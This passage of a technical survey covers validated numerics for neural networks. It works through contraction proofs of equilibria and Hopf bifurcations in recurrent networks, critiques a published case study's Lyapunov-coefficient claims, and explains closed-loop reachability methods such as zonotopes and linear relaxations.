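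For a symmetric matrix J, checking how nearly Jv equals λv is a rigorous test of a computed eigenvalue λ and eigenvector v. *symveig* (2026) uses the fact that, for an eigenvector of length 1, the error in the eigenvalue is at most the length of Jv - λv. Jacobians of controlled machines are seldom symmetric, and for them this check can get stability wrong. For example, if J has rows (-0.1, 100) and (0.001, -0.1), then for λ = -0.1 and v = (1, 0), Jv - λv has length only 0.001, which seems to confirm a stable eigenvalue. The true eigenvalues are about 0.216 and -0.416, so the equilibrium is unstable.

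Sample-and-hold also changes the stability test. In the running example, sampling with period h leaves the equilibria unchanged, but a small deviation from 0 is multiplied by about 2 - eʰ in each period. For the equilibrium at 0 to be stable, this factor must have absolute value below 1, which requires h to be less than ln 3, about 1.10 time units. With slower sampling, the equilibrium still exists but is no longer stable. For several state variables, the eigenvalues of the map from one sample to the next must all have absolute value below 1.

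### ReLU networks

Many controllers use ReLU neurons, which output max(0, x). The slope of this function jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 0, so it has no second derivative there. Kuehn and Queirolo remark that recurrent networks used in practice need not be differentiable, but they restrict their proofs to smooth networks.

A ReLU network is easier to handle than a smooth one away from its kinks. Suppose we replace the running controller with u = -2 clip(x), where clip(x) equals x between -1 and 1 and stays at -1 or 1 outside. Two ReLU neurons can produce this function. For x above 1, the closed loop is x' = x - 2. With the guess 1.9 and A = 1, Y is 0.1 and both Z1 and Z2 are zero. R can be as large as 0.9, the distance to the kink at 1. Exactly one equilibrium, x = 2, therefore lies between 1 and 2.8. *Spiderweb central configurations*, a 2018 study of gravitating bodies, similarly caps the radius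 to keep the ball away from collisions, where the equations divide by zero.

The contraction argument can still work if the ball has to include a kink, because it only requires a bound on how far T stretches distances. In one dimension, if the slopes on the two sides of the kink are 0.5 and 1, choosing A = 4/3 makes T shrink distances to at most a third. The argument fails for slopes of -1 and 1. No proof that tolerates small errors can establish exactly one zero in that case, because the function |x| - c has two zeros for a small positive c and none for a small negative c.

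### Periodic orbits

For an oscillation, the unknown is a closed curve, which a return map can reduce to finitely many numbers. Given a surface that the orbit crosses, P(x) is the state in which a trajectory starting at x on the surface next crosses it in the same direction. Periodic orbits that close after one return correspond to zeros of F(x) = P(x) - x. Evaluating P and its derivative rigorously requires enclosures of trajectories.

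Networks that move in discrete steps need no surface. With the update step e = 2.5, the network version of the running example settled into alternating between about 0.584 and -0.584. One update sends x to 3.5x - 5 tanh(x), so such an alternation is a nonzero solution of 3.5x - 5 tanh(x) = -x, that is, a zero of

F(x) = 4.5x - 5 tanh(x).

At 0.584, with A = 1.135 and R = 0.01, the bounds are Y = 0.00019, Z1 = 0.0001 and Z2 = 4.5. With these bounds, r = 0.0002 passes the test, so the network does alternate. A small deviation shrinks to about 1.4 per cent of its size over two updates, which explains why the simulation settled there.

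For differential equations, an alternative to the return map is to write the orbit as a Fourier series, an infinite sum of waves, and solve for its coefficients. van den Berg, Lessard and Queirolo (2020) do this in *Rigorous verification of Hopf bifurcations via desingularization and continuation*. They rescale time so that the orbit always takes 2π, which makes the true period one of the unknowns. They also add a phase condition that fixes which point on the orbit counts as time zero. Without it, shifting the starting point would give infinitely many solutions for the same orbit, and DF would have no inverse. The computer handles finitely many coefficients, and estimates derived by hand bound the rest.

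This works most easily for polynomial equations, and tanh is not a polynomial. Adding variables gets around the problem. In the running example, setting w = tanh(x) gives

x' = x - 2w,  w' = (1 - w²)(x - 2w),

which is polynomial. The larger system also has solutions in which w differs from tanh(x), so the proof has to enforce the relation at one moment, after which it persists. A network with 100 tanh neurons would need up to 100 extra variables.

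The stability of a periodic orbit depends on numbers called Floquet exponents. One is always zero, because a shift along the orbit neither grows nor shrinks. A positive exponent means nearby trajectories move away from the orbit. Castelli and Lessard enclose the exponents for an orbit of the Lorenz equations, starting from a 3 by 3 matrix whose entries they know to within a millionth. The matrix they print has eigenvalues near -13.96, 0 and 0.30, so the orbit is unstable.

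Properties of an equilibrium can also imply that periodic orbits exist. *Spatial relative equilibria and periodic solutions of the Coulomb (n+1)-body problem* (2021) validates equilibria and then checks the conditions of a theorem that guarantees families of periodic orbits. Kuehn and Queirolo use a related approach based on Hopf bifurcations.

### When the check fails

A failed check does not settle whether an equilibrium exists, and often it fails because the guess is too poor. In the running example, a guess of 1.5 with A = 1.566 gives a Y of about 0.49. A ball with a radius that large includes states where F' changes quickly, so no radius passes. Two Newton steps from 1.5 lead to about 1.916, where the check succeeds easily.

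The proof can also fail because of a poor choice of R. For example, the guess 1.8 with A = 1.26 gives Y = 0.118. R = 0.1 fails because r must exceed Y, which is already larger than R. R = 0.2 succeeds with r = 0.132. R = 1.8 fails because plain interval arithmetic on the range from 0 to 3.6 can only bound F'' by about 4, compared with 0.59 for R = 0.2, and this makes Z2 so large that the polynomial is positive everywhere. Trying several values of R takes little computation, and success with any of them is a valid proof.

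A nearly singular derivative is harder to repair. If the controller's gain is 1.01 instead of 2, the positive equilibrium moves down to about 0.173 and F' there is only about 0.02. A must be about 51, which raises Z2 to about 17. A quadratic with these coefficients takes negative values only if Y is below roughly 0.015, so the guess must be very good. At a gain of exactly 1, the three equilibria merge at 0, and no suitable A exists because F' is zero there.

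Breden, Lessard and Vanicat met this limit in *Global bifurcation diagram of steady states of systems of PDEs* (2015) when they followed steady states of a model of competing species. They proved that their computed branches are correct except in small neighbourhoods of the points where branches appear to meet. Computing with more digits doesn't help at the meeting point itself, but changing F can. Lessard and Pugliese add the conditions for merging to the equations and treat two parameters as unknowns. The enlarged problem normally has an invertible derivative where the original one doesn't.

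### Equilibria that the search never found

Even when every check succeeds, the list of equilibria may be incomplete. Newton's method can end up far from where it started. In the running example, it reaches 1.915 from a guess of 0.9 but -1.915 from a guess of 0.85. A search with too few guesses can miss an equilibrium, and validating the others won't show that one is missing. Breden and colleagues therefore claim "at least eleven" coexisting steady states for one parameter value.

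For a controller, a missing equilibrium may be the dangerous one, such as a stable state in which the machine gets stuck. Excluding it requires a proof about the whole region. In the running example, such a proof is short:

- For x above 2 there is no equilibrium, because 2 tanh(x) is always less than 2.
- Between -0.8 and 0.8, F' is negative throughout, so 0 is the only equilibrium.
- Between 0.8 and 1.82, interval arithmetic on 21 pieces of width 0.05 shows that F is negative.
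- Between 1.82 and 2.02, the radii polynomial has already shown that there is exactly one.

The negative side follows by symmetry. The same strategy works in several dimensions, but the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Cutting the range of each of the cruise controller's six state variables into 100 pieces would give 10¹² boxes.

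## The first case study: oscillations in recurrent networks of up to 400 units

In a case study published as a preprint in 2022 and in a journal in 2024, Kuehn and Queirolo prove that periodic orbits exist by finding Hopf bifurcations. These are parameter values at which a pair of complex eigenvalues of the Jacobian crosses the imaginary axis. Small deviations from the equilibrium spiral inwards on one side of the crossing and outwards on the other. Near the crossing, the system has small periodic orbits around the equilibrium.

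### A network whose eigenvalues cross together

The networks in the study have n units, whose states follow

x' = tanh(Mx),  M = W - Wᵀ + γI.

Here W is an n by n matrix of weights, Wᵀ is its transpose, and I is the identity matrix. The function tanh acts on each coordinate separately. The matrix W - Wᵀ is antisymmetric, so its weight from unit 1 to unit 2 is the negative of its weight from unit 2 to unit 1. The shift γ is a number the designer sets. Input and bias are zero, so x = 0 is an equilibrium, and the Jacobian there is M.

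Two units are enough to see the effect of γ:

x1' = tanh(γx1 + 2x2),  x2' = tanh(-2x1 + γx2).

The eigenvalues at 0 are γ + 2i and γ - 2i, so the equilibrium is stable for negative γ and unstable for positive γ. The same holds in any number of dimensions, because an antisymmetric matrix has only imaginary eigenvalues (possibly including zero) and adding γI adds γ to each. In a network with 400 units, up to 200 pairs therefore cross the imaginary axis together at γ = 0. The usual Hopf theorem doesn't cover this case because it requires one pair to cross alone.

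Kuehn and Queirolo separate the pairs by adding a small random matrix P to M, arguing that weights computed from data would not be exactly antisymmetric anyway. Each pair then crosses when γ equals minus the real part of the corresponding eigenvalues of W - Wᵀ + P. They draw the entries of W from a standard normal distribution and make those of P about a tenth as large. By a first-order estimate, the crossing values then have a standard deviation of about 0.07, so the 200 crossings of a 400-unit network should lie roughly between -0.2 and 0.2. This agrees with their plot of a trajectory of the 400-unit network at γ = 0.2017, which they describe as slightly above the largest crossing.

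### The Hopf equations

To apply the radii polynomial, Kuehn and Queirolo write the bifurcation as a zero of a function. At a Hopf point, the Jacobian J has an eigenvalue iω, where ω is the frequency of the oscillation. Its eigenvector v is complex, so they split it into a real part p and an imaginary part q. The equations are

f(x, γ) = 0,
Jp + ωq = 0,
Jq - ωp = 0,
c·p = 0,
c·q = 1.

The top line makes x an equilibrium. The next two are the real and imaginary parts of Jv = iωv. The last two use a fixed vector c to pick out one eigenvector. The system has 3n + 2 equations and 3n + 2 unknowns (n coordinates each for x, p and q, plus γ and ω), or 1,202 of each when n = 400.

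A starting point for Newton's method is easy to find here: x = 0, γ = 0 and any eigenvalue of M with its eigenvector. The bounds Y and Z1 can be calculated directly with interval arithmetic. Z2 is harder because the second derivative of 1,202 functions in 1,202 unknowns is an array with about 1.7 billion entries. Kuehn and Queirolo multiply it by a vector whose coordinates are all the interval [-1, 1]. This covers every direction at once and leaves only a matrix to bound.

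A solution of these equations may not be an ordinary Hopf bifurcation, because a second pair of eigenvalues could be on the imaginary axis at the same γ. The study rules this out with INTLAB's validated eigenvalues. It then computes an interval guaranteed to contain the first Lyapunov coefficient, which measures whether the nonlinear terms damp a small oscillation (negative) or amplify it (positive). For a single pair at the edge of stability, a negative coefficient gives a stable periodic orbit on the side of the bifurcation where the equilibrium is unstable, and a positive one gives an unstable orbit on the side where the equilibrium is stable.

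Beer (2021), in *The Global Structure of Codimension-2 Local Bifurcations in Continuous-Time Recurrent Neural Networks*, gives the general formula. It has one term with third derivatives and two with second derivatives, which involve the inverses of J and of 2iωI - J. Kuehn and Queirolo print a shorter version without these inverses, which is correct only for two-dimensional systems. This makes no difference for their main network, because the second derivative of tanh is zero at 0 and only the third-derivative term remains. Working it out gives

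ℓ = ω² × imaginary part of Σ ūₖ vₖ |vₖ|²,

where the eigenvector v has length 1, the bar denotes complex conjugation, and u is the eigenvector of the transposed Jacobian for -iω, scaled so that Σ ūₖ vₖ = 1. For a network whose second derivatives don't vanish at the equilibrium, the printed formula could give the wrong coefficient.

### Results

The code handled dimensions from 2 to 400. These are the results for the networks that the paper describes individually:

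| Network | Parameter varied | Validated Hopf bifurcations |
|---|---|---|
| 400 units | shift γ | 198 of the 200 found numerically |
| 20 units | shift γ | 10 |
| 4 units | shift γ, rescaled | 2 |
| 6 units | one diagonal weight | 3 |
| 6 units | one off-diagonal weight | 1 |
| 6 units, three layers | shift γ, shared by all layers | number not stated |

In the 20-unit network, MatCont, a widely used program for following equilibria and periodic orbits numerically, found only nine of the ten Hopf bifurcations, some of which were very close together. It could also recognise the validated ones when given a suitable starting point. This is a practical reason to use the Hopf equations even without the proof, since solving them from each eigenvalue pair in turn is less likely to miss a bifurcation.

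One possible cause of failure is a singular M at the bifurcation, which makes the derivative of the Hopf equations non-invertible. Kuehn and Queirolo say that this is rare, but not whether it explains the two failures at n = 400. If the 200 bifurcations belong to 200 different complex pairs, those pairs make up all 400 eigenvalues and none of them is zero, so M cannot have been exactly singular, though it could still have been close to singular.

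The variants with a single changing weight test the method better than the main network does. Changing γ moves every eigenvalue to the right at speed exactly 1, while changing a single weight moves each eigenvalue at its own speed, possibly to the left. In simulations without error bounds, changing the off-diagonal weight also produced periodic orbits over longer parameter ranges. In the three-layer network, the right-hand side applies tanh three times in succession, and the amount of computation grows with the number of layers times the number of units.

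### Crossing speed and the Lyapunov coefficient

The Hopf theorem requires the eigenvalues to cross the imaginary axis with non-zero speed. Kuehn and Queirolo write that this is "equivalent to the first Lyapunov coefficient being non-zero", and they check only the coefficient. The two conditions are different. Beer, who follows the same textbook, lists them separately and treats a vanishing coefficient as a separate type of bifurcation.

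The two-unit network above is a counterexample. Its eigenvalues cross at speed 1, but its Lyapunov coefficient is zero. To see this, set γ = 0 and follow the quantity

log cosh(2x1) + log cosh(2x2)

along a trajectory. Its rate of change is 2 tanh(2x1) tanh(2x2) - 2 tanh(2x2) tanh(2x1), which is zero. Every trajectory apart from the equilibrium therefore runs around a closed curve, and the nonlinear terms neither damp nor amplify the oscillation. For any other γ, the network has no periodic orbit at all, because the flow expands areas everywhere (γ > 0) or shrinks them everywhere (γ < 0), while a closed orbit would keep the area inside it constant.

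The mistake has little effect on the main result. The existence of periodic orbits depends on the crossing speed, and the Lyapunov coefficient only determines on which side of the crossing they lie and whether they attract. In the main network, the speed is 1 by construction. In the variants, the contraction proof already proves that it is nonzero. If it were zero, a small change in γ, with matching changes in x, ω and v, would still solve the Hopf equations to first order, so their derivative would not be invertible. A successful radii polynomial proves that it is. Blanco and Lessard (2026), in *Rigorous Validation of Cusp Bifurcations of Stationary Periodic Patterns*, use the same idea for cusps, where three equilibria merge. There, an invertible derivative implies both conditions of this kind, so they don't check either one separately. For a Hopf bifurcation, the Lyapunov coefficient still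 has to be calculated separately, because it involves third derivatives and the derivative of the Hopf equations contains only first and second ones.

The case study's appendix reports only that "the majority" of the coefficient checks succeeded. If a check failed but the other conditions hold, the periodic orbits still exist.

### Are all the new orbits unstable?

Kuehn and Queirolo report that every coefficient they computed was positive and conclude that all the new periodic orbits are unstable. The conclusion is mostly right, but for a different reason. As γ rises, the first pair of eigenvalues to cross makes the equilibrium unstable. Every later pair crosses when the equilibrium already repels in some directions, and a small orbit that forms there also repels in those directions, whatever the sign of its coefficient. In a network with 200 crossings, this alone makes 199 of the new orbits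 unstable, and only the orbit from the first crossing can be stable.

The paper reports that all the Lyapunov coefficients are positive, which is hard to believe. Reversing time turns x' = tanh(Mx) into x' = tanh(-Mx), which belongs to the same family, with Wᵀ in place of W and the signs of γ and P reversed. It also reverses the sign of the Lyapunov coefficient. Because the weights are normally distributed around zero, the reversed network is exactly as probable as the original, so positive and negative coefficients should be equally common.

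Adding the matrix P with rows (0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, -0.1) to the two-unit network gives a small example with a negative coefficient. The eigenvalues still cross at γ = 0, now with a frequency of about 1.995, and the formula gives ℓ ≈ -0.005, so the network has a small stable oscillation for γ slightly above 0. Swapping the signs of the two diagonal entries of P changes ℓ to +0.005.

The study's own four-unit network in the table, for which Kuehn and Queirolo print all the weights, is another counterexample. Its bifurcations lie at about -0.15 and -0.33 on their rescaled axis, and a perturbation calculation from those weights gives coefficients of about 0.008 and -0.001. Both orbits are unstable, since the one with the negative coefficient appears when the other pair of eigenvalues is already on the unstable side. But the coefficients have opposite signs, so the calculation behind the published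 claim probably contains an error.

In the final report on the fellowship that supported this work, Queirolo writes more cautiously that the orbits were unstable "in most of the examples". For a machine, the exceptions would matter most, because the machine can settle into a stable oscillation and keep it up.

### How demanding the test was

This system of 1,202 equations is easier than its size suggests, because the equilibrium is known exactly in advance and the crossing values follow from the eigenvalues of one matrix, W - Wᵀ + P. For the main network, a validated eigenvalue calculation would have been enough to locate every bifurcation and prove that the eigenvalue pairs cross separately. The full Hopf equations are needed when the equilibrium moves with the parameter or has no formula, as is usual for a plant with a neural controller.

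The weights were random, so the results concern a typical untrained network of this design. The input was zero throughout, although a recurrent network normally receives new data at each step. With a changing input, x = 0 would generally not be an equilibrium, and this form of the Hopf theorem would not apply.

The proof is also local. It establishes small periodic orbits close to each bifurcation, but the larger orbits in the paper's diagrams come from MatCont and have no error bounds. van den Berg and colleagues had already developed a way to prove such branches for polynomial equations. Near a Hopf point, the periodic orbit shrinks to the equilibrium, so an ordinary contraction proof cannot tell the two apart. They therefore write the orbit as

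u(t) = y + a z(t),

where y is the equilibrium, a is the amplitude, and z is an oscillation whose size they fix. Substituting this into the differential equation and dividing by a leaves an equation for z that still makes sense at a = 0, where it becomes the linearised equation. The branch then passes smoothly through the Hopf point, and the computer can prove it piece by piece. In one example, a four-dimensional model of the atmosphere, they follow a complete branch from one Hopf bifurcation to another. A tanh network would first need the extra variables that make its equations polynomial.

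The case study doesn't support Queirolo's suggestion, in her report, that detecting Hopf bifurcations can show when a model's learning is stagnating. Its trajectories describe the state of a network with fixed weights, whereas stagnation concerns how the weights change during training. Kuehn and Queirolo mention training as possible future work and note that the number of weights grows with the square of the number of units.

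The networks in the study don't control anything. With a plant attached, one could use the same equations to find the gain or speed at which a controlled machine starts to oscillate, but f would then have to include the plant's equations of motion. The 400 units also aren't comparable with network sizes in closed-loop benchmarks, because a tool there has to bound whole sets of trajectories.

### From the equation to the network that runs

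Everything so far concerns the differential equation, but the network itself takes Euler steps, x(t+1) = x(t) + e tanh(Mx(t)). One step multiplies a small deviation along an eigenvector with eigenvalue μ by 1 + eμ. At a Hopf point μ = iω, and the multiplier has size

|1 + ieω| = √(1 + e²ω²),

which is greater than 1 for every positive e. The differential equation is exactly on the edge of stability there, but the running network is already unstable. With e = 0.1 and ω = 2, the factor is about 1.02 per step, and a small deviation grows about sevenfold in 100 steps. One turn of the oscillation takes about 31 steps, during which the deviation nearly doubles.

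The running network changes stability earlier, when |1 + e(γ + iω)| = 1. Solving for γ gives

γ = (√(1 - e²ω²) - 1)/e ≈ -eω²/2.

For e = 0.1 and ω = 2, this is about -0.20 instead of 0. The error is as large as the range over which P spreads the crossings of the 400-unit network.

High frequencies make the gap much wider. If eω is greater than 1, the multiplier is larger than 1 for every γ, so that pair never crosses. The highest frequency in a 400-unit network with standard normal weights should be near 57, according to random-matrix theory. With e = 0.1, roughly three quarters of the 200 pairs have frequencies above 10, so they never cross in the running network. Even with e = 0.001, the fastest pair would cross at about -1.6. The order of the crossings would then depend mainly on frequency and hardly on P. Smaller weights would reduce both the frequencies and the gap.

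In Rychlik's example, a numerical scheme added an oscillation that the differential equation lacks. Here the scheme shifts or removes the point where an oscillation begins. Proving the claim directly about the discrete system solves both problems. The Hopf equations then need a small change. The eigenvalue must equal (exp(iθ) - 1)/e for some angle θ, instead of iω, which leaves the number of unknowns the same. The discrete counterpart of a Hopf bifurcation is a Neimark–Sacker bifurcation, which usually creates a closed curve of states around the equilibrium. The state moves around this curve but need not return exactly to where it started.

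Existing methods apply more directly when the state repeats exactly after a fixed number of steps. *A Practical Guide to Rigorously Locate Periodic Orbits in Discrete Dynamics* (2025) proves that stable and unstable orbits with periods from 2 to 80 steps exist in two models from biology, even where the surrounding motion looks chaotic.

### Scale and the work that was planned

Queirolo's fellowship ran from February 2022 to September 2024, and her report describes the obstacles. Validation requires at least four times as much computation, and the networks already take a lot of computation to run. Standard ways of simplifying a system tend to remove one dimension at a time, which helps little when there are hundreds. She proposes separating slow variables from fast ones, so that a proof could treat the slow ones as nearly constant or the fast ones as noise. When the fellowship ended, it was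 still unknown where in a network such a separation exists.

The case study also lacked a search for equilibria. Queirolo writes that it "initially overlooked" this step because the chosen network has a unique equilibrium, but other networks can have many. Kubica, Hoser and Wiliński (2020) had already applied interval methods, which can search the whole range of states for equilibria, to Hopfield-type networks. In these networks, the units act on one another but not on themselves, and each state can take any value between -1 and 1.

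Her group also studied chaos, mainly using the finite-time Lyapunov exponent, which measures how quickly neighbouring trajectories separate over a limited period (and is unrelated to the first Lyapunov coefficient, despite the name). In a network that sorts points into two classes, this exponent helped reveal the boundary between the classes, but the results were numerically unstable. The standard algorithms converge as time goes to infinity, but a network runs only for a short time. Queirolo hoped that validated computation would fix this and expected a paper on detecting chaos to appear in early 2025.

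Two related papers, neither about artificial neural networks, appeared during or soon after the fellowship. With Kevin Church, she extended the validation of Hopf bifurcations from one changing parameter to two. With Iacopo Longo and Kuehn, she validated Lyapunov exponents for two branches of periodic orbits in a model of a nerve cell.

### Other networks without a plant

In the 2000s, before the case study, Xiao-Song Yang and others used computer-assisted arguments to study chaos in Hopfield and cellular networks with only a few units. They looked for a horseshoe, a region that the flow stretches and folds back across itself. A horseshoe implies infinitely many periodic orbits, as well as trajectories that switch between parts of the region in any order. But it need not attract nearby trajectories, so a simulation could still settle into regular motion.

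More recently, Gupta, Banavar and Bizyaeva (2025), in *Bounds of Validity for Bifurcations of Equilibria*, examined how far from a bifurcation the local theory can be trusted, which bears on the limits of the case study. For Hopfield networks and a related type, they use analysis instead of computer proof to derive an explicit neighbourhood in which a reduced equation gives the correct equilibria. Their result covers equilibria that appear or merge, not oscillations.

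In *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, Jones (2026) applies interval proofs to a much larger trained network, the 24-layer language model Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. Normally such a model outputs a probability for each possible next token (a word or word fragment), and the program picks one and feeds it back. Here, the program instead feeds back the average of the vectors that represent the tokens, weighted by their probabilities. With a fixed prompt, the loop becomes a discrete dynamical system whose state is a vector of 896 numbers.

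Jones proves that this system has an attracting orbit with a period of eight steps at one parameter setting, and attracting orbits with periods of two and three steps at another. The proof treats all states of an orbit as unknowns (7,168 numbers for the longest orbit) and uses a contraction test closely related to the radii polynomial. To show that the eight-step orbit doesn't repeat sooner, Jones checks that its starting state differs from the states one, two and four steps later.

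To prove that an orbit attracts, Jones multiplies the Jacobians around it and bounds the size of the product. For the two-step and three-step orbits, the test failed after one and two rounds, because these matrices stretch some deviations before shrinking them. After eight rounds, the bounds were about 0.00000002 and 0.001, so both orbits attract.

This result overcomes two limitations of the 2022 study. The weights come from training, and the proof is about the discrete system itself, so there is no gap between a differential equation and its Euler steps. But the proved regions of attraction are very small. Jones shows that states within 2⁻⁶⁸¹ (about 10⁻²⁰⁵) of the two-step orbit's computed centre converge to the orbit. No one has proved that the loop reaches that orbit from its actual starting state.

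The proof also describes exact arithmetic with the stored weights, whereas a computer rounds at every step. Jones tested the effect of rounding by changing only how the program grouped its calculations. In double precision, this changed the text of 7 of 192 periodic loops and 173 of 192 chaotic ones. In bfloat16, a much coarser number format common in language models, almost all runs diverged within one or two steps, including periodic ones. The evidence for chaos comes from simulation, and Jones does not claim to have proved it.

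An independent program rechecked the final inequalities of the eight-step proof in exact arithmetic, but not the large interval calculations behind them. Those calculations were run only once and rely on Python, FLINT and Arb being correct.

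## Enclosing all trajectories from a set of starting states

The proofs so far concern single objects, such as one equilibrium or one periodic orbit. A claim like "no starting state in this set leads to a collision within five seconds" is about infinitely many trajectories, so a tool has to bound them all together. For each control period in turn, the tool takes a set that contains every possible state at the start of the period and computes a set that contains every possible state at the end.

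### One control period

Suppose the running example, with its plant x' = x + u, uses sample-and-hold with a period of 0.1, and the sampled state lies between 1 and 1.1.

1. Bound the network's output over the current set. By the earlier interval calculation, 2 tanh(x) lies between 1.523 and 1.601, so u lies between -1.601 and -1.523.
2. Find a rough set that contains the motion over the whole period. We guess 0.9 to 1.2. Inside this set, x' = x + u lies between -0.701 and -0.323, so in 0.1 time units the state can fall by at most 0.0701 and cannot rise. It therefore stays between 0.9299 and 1.1, well inside the guess. This proves that the guess was right, because a trajectory would have to reach the edge of the guessed set before leaving it, and it can't get there in time.
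3. Tighten the result with a Taylor expansion. For some moment s during the period, x(0.1) = x(0) + 0.1 x'(0) + 0.005 x''(s). Since u is constant, x'' equals x', and the rough set bounds it between -0.672 and -0.423. The last term, called the remainder, is therefore between -0.0034 and -0.0021. The other two terms add up to 1.1 x(0) + 0.1 u, which lies between 0.9399 and 1.0577. The state after one period is thus between 0.9365 and 1.0556.
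4. Pass this interval on as the starting set for the next period.

The states actually reachable after the period run from about 0.945 to 1.047, an interval 0.102 wide, compared with 0.119 for the computed interval. Most of the excess comes from treating u as independent of x, a problem that gets much worse over many periods.

The set in step 2 can be rough because the expansion multiplies the set's error by 0.005. Adding terms to the expansion makes this factor smaller. *Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems by Integrating Taylor Models and Zonotopes* (Schilling, Forets and Guadalupe, 2021) uses expansions of order 10 in one of its analyses.

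Step 2 can also fail. With a period of 1 instead of 0.1, no interval passes the check, even though the trajectories are well behaved. The tool then divides the period into shorter integration steps and keeps the command u fixed across them. A convenient way to keep it fixed is to add u to the plant as an extra state variable with u' = 0, as in *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues, 2022).

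### The times between samples

A machine can be safe at every sampled time but unsafe between samples. A cart that starts at position 0 with velocity 1 and constant acceleration -2 returns to 0 after one second, but reaches 0.25 halfway through. If there is a wall at 0.2, checking the position only once per second would miss the collision.

The rough set contains the state at every moment of the period, so comparing it with the unsafe set closes this gap. Leaving the time t in the Taylor formula and letting it range over the whole period gives a tighter set. Kochdumper and colleagues compute two sets for each period. The first encloses the states at the end of the period and becomes the starting set for the next period. The specification has to hold on the second set, which encloses the states throughout the period.

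Some methods prove results only for a discrete approximation of the plant. In *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) verify a discrete map that advances the plant by one step of a standard Runge–Kutta formula. Extending such a proof to the differential equation at the sampling times requires a bound on the formula's error at each step, and covering the times in between requires another enclosure. Xie and Alanwar describe both additions but leave them out because they would be the same for the two methods they compare.

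### Losing the link between state and command

The simplest closed-loop tool alternates between two existing ones. A network verifier turns a set of states into a set of commands, and a plant integrator turns both sets into the next set of states. Although every step is correct, the result is often useless.

The running example shows why. An Euler step of 0.1 gives

x_new = 1.1x + 0.1u,  u = -2 tanh(x).

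Let x start between -0.01 and 0.01. The network verifier bounds u between -0.02 and 0.02. The integrator then adds 1.1x, which is at most 0.011 in size, to 0.1u, which is at most 0.002, and returns a half-width of 0.013. The computed set has grown by a factor of 1.3. But u is almost exactly -2x, so x_new is almost exactly 0.9x and the true set shrinks.

| Steps | Half-width, plant and network bounded separately | Half-width, true set |
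|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.013 | 0.0090 |
| 10 | 0.138 | 0.0035 |
| 21 | 1.95 | 0.0011 |

After 21 steps, the enclosure extends past the unstable equilibria at 1.915 and -1.915, so the tool can no longer rule out that the machine escapes. The bounds include a state of 0.01 with a command of +0.02, which would push the state further from zero. The network never issues that command in that state, but the integrator received only the range of commands, not which command goes with which state.

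A smaller time step makes the separate bounds grow faster. With step h, they grow by a factor of about 1 + 3h per step, so over one time unit they grow by a factor of 13.8 for h = 0.1 and 19.2 for h = 0.01. Integrating the plant exactly doesn't help either, since it raises the growth factor per period of 0.1 from 1.30 to about 1.32.

If the plant multiplies a small deviation by p in one step and the network's command adds k times the deviation, the deviation's size changes by a factor of |p + k|, but bounding the two effects separately gives |p| + |k|. The gap is large when p and k have opposite signs, which is typical of a controller that stabilises an unstable plant.

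This is a case of the dependency problem, which also made the interval bounds on x - 2 tanh(x) too wide. Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, give an example in which only the way of writing a formula matters. In simplified notation, let a lie between 0.5 and 1, b between -2 and -1.5, and c between -1 and 1. The expressions

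2a²c + 2ab + a²  and  2a(b + a(c + 0.5))

are equal, but interval arithmetic bounds the first by [-5.75, 1.5] and the second by [-5, 0]. Only the second form proves that the value is never positive.

A linear relaxation restores the link in the running example. For x between -0.01 and 0.01, tanh(x) differs from x by less than 0.0000004, so the command satisfies

-2x - 0.0000008 ≤ u ≤ -2x + 0.0000008.

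These bounds are functions of x, so the integrator can substitute them into 1.1x + 0.1u before evaluating anything. The result is 0.9x plus or minus 0.00000008. After ten steps, the half-width is 0.0035, which matches the true value to the digits shown. In the earlier calculation with x between 1 and 1.1, a linear relaxation reduces the computed width from 0.119 to 0.104, and the true width is 0.102.

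### What different set representations keep

A tool can represent a set of states and commands in several ways, which differ in how much of the dependence between variables they preserve.

A box has one interval per variable and preserves no links. A zonotope is the set of points

c + ζ₁g₁ + ... + ζₚgₚ,  with every factor ζ between -1 and 1,

where the vectors g are its generators. Two variables that contain the same factor move together, so a zonotope preserves linear links. Weights and biases act on it exactly, and a tool needs to approximate only the activation functions. But a zonotope is always convex and symmetric about its centre, so it cannot follow a curved set.

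A polynomial zonotope allows powers and products of the factors, such as ζ₁² or ζ₁³ζ₂, so it can be curved. A Taylor model is also a polynomial, but its error term is a box. A linear relaxation describes a function instead of a set, with one linear function below it and another above. Verifiers build it layer by layer, and it is exact wherever the network only multiplies by weights and adds biases.

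The table compares enclosures of the pair (x, tanh(x)) for x between -1 and 1. The factors a and b vary independently between -1 and 1, and the thickness is the range of values that an enclosure allows for tanh(x) at a given x.

| Representation | x | tanh(x) | Thickness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | a | 0.762b | 1.52 |
| Taylor model, degree 3 | a | a - a³/3 ± 0.095 | 0.19 |
| Zonotope | a | 0.816a + 0.055b | 0.11 |
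| Linear relaxation | a | between 0.816a - 0.055 and 0.816a + 0.055 | 0.11 |
| Polynomial zonotope, degree 3 | a | 0.973a - 0.215a³ + 0.006b | 0.012 |

No polynomial zonotope can represent such a curve exactly. Xie and Alanwar prove this for the sigmoid function, so even a high-degree approximation needs an error term.

A cubic Taylor polynomial does worse here than a straight line because it is extremely accurate near its centre but less accurate farther away, and a tool needs accuracy across the whole set. The other coefficients in the table come from fitting the curve over the whole interval.

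For wider sets, raising the degree of the Taylor polynomial makes the approximation worse. The series for tanh around 0 converges only for x between -π/2 and π/2 (about 1.571), because tanh has singularities at that distance from 0 in the complex plane. At x = 1.9, the degree-5 polynomial gives 2.92 and the degree-9 polynomial gives 5.15, while tanh(1.9) is 0.956. Every starting state between -1.9 and 1.9 is safe in the running example, but no single Taylor expansion of tanh around 0 can show this.

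Xie and Alanwar replace Taylor polynomials with Chebyshev polynomials fitted to the whole interval, which have no such limit. For 1/(1 + 25x²) between -1 and 1 with degree 10, their Taylor enclosure is about 30 million times as wide as the true range, and their Chebyshev enclosure is 1.3 times as wide. They report that in discrete time the change also turned some closed-loop verdicts from unknown to proved. It makes no difference for plants with polynomial equations, which don't need this approximation.

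### The wrapping effect

With one state variable, every connected set of states is an interval, so enclosing the set in a box between steps adds no states. With two or more variables, the box can include states outside the set, which makes boxing a second source of growth in the enclosure.

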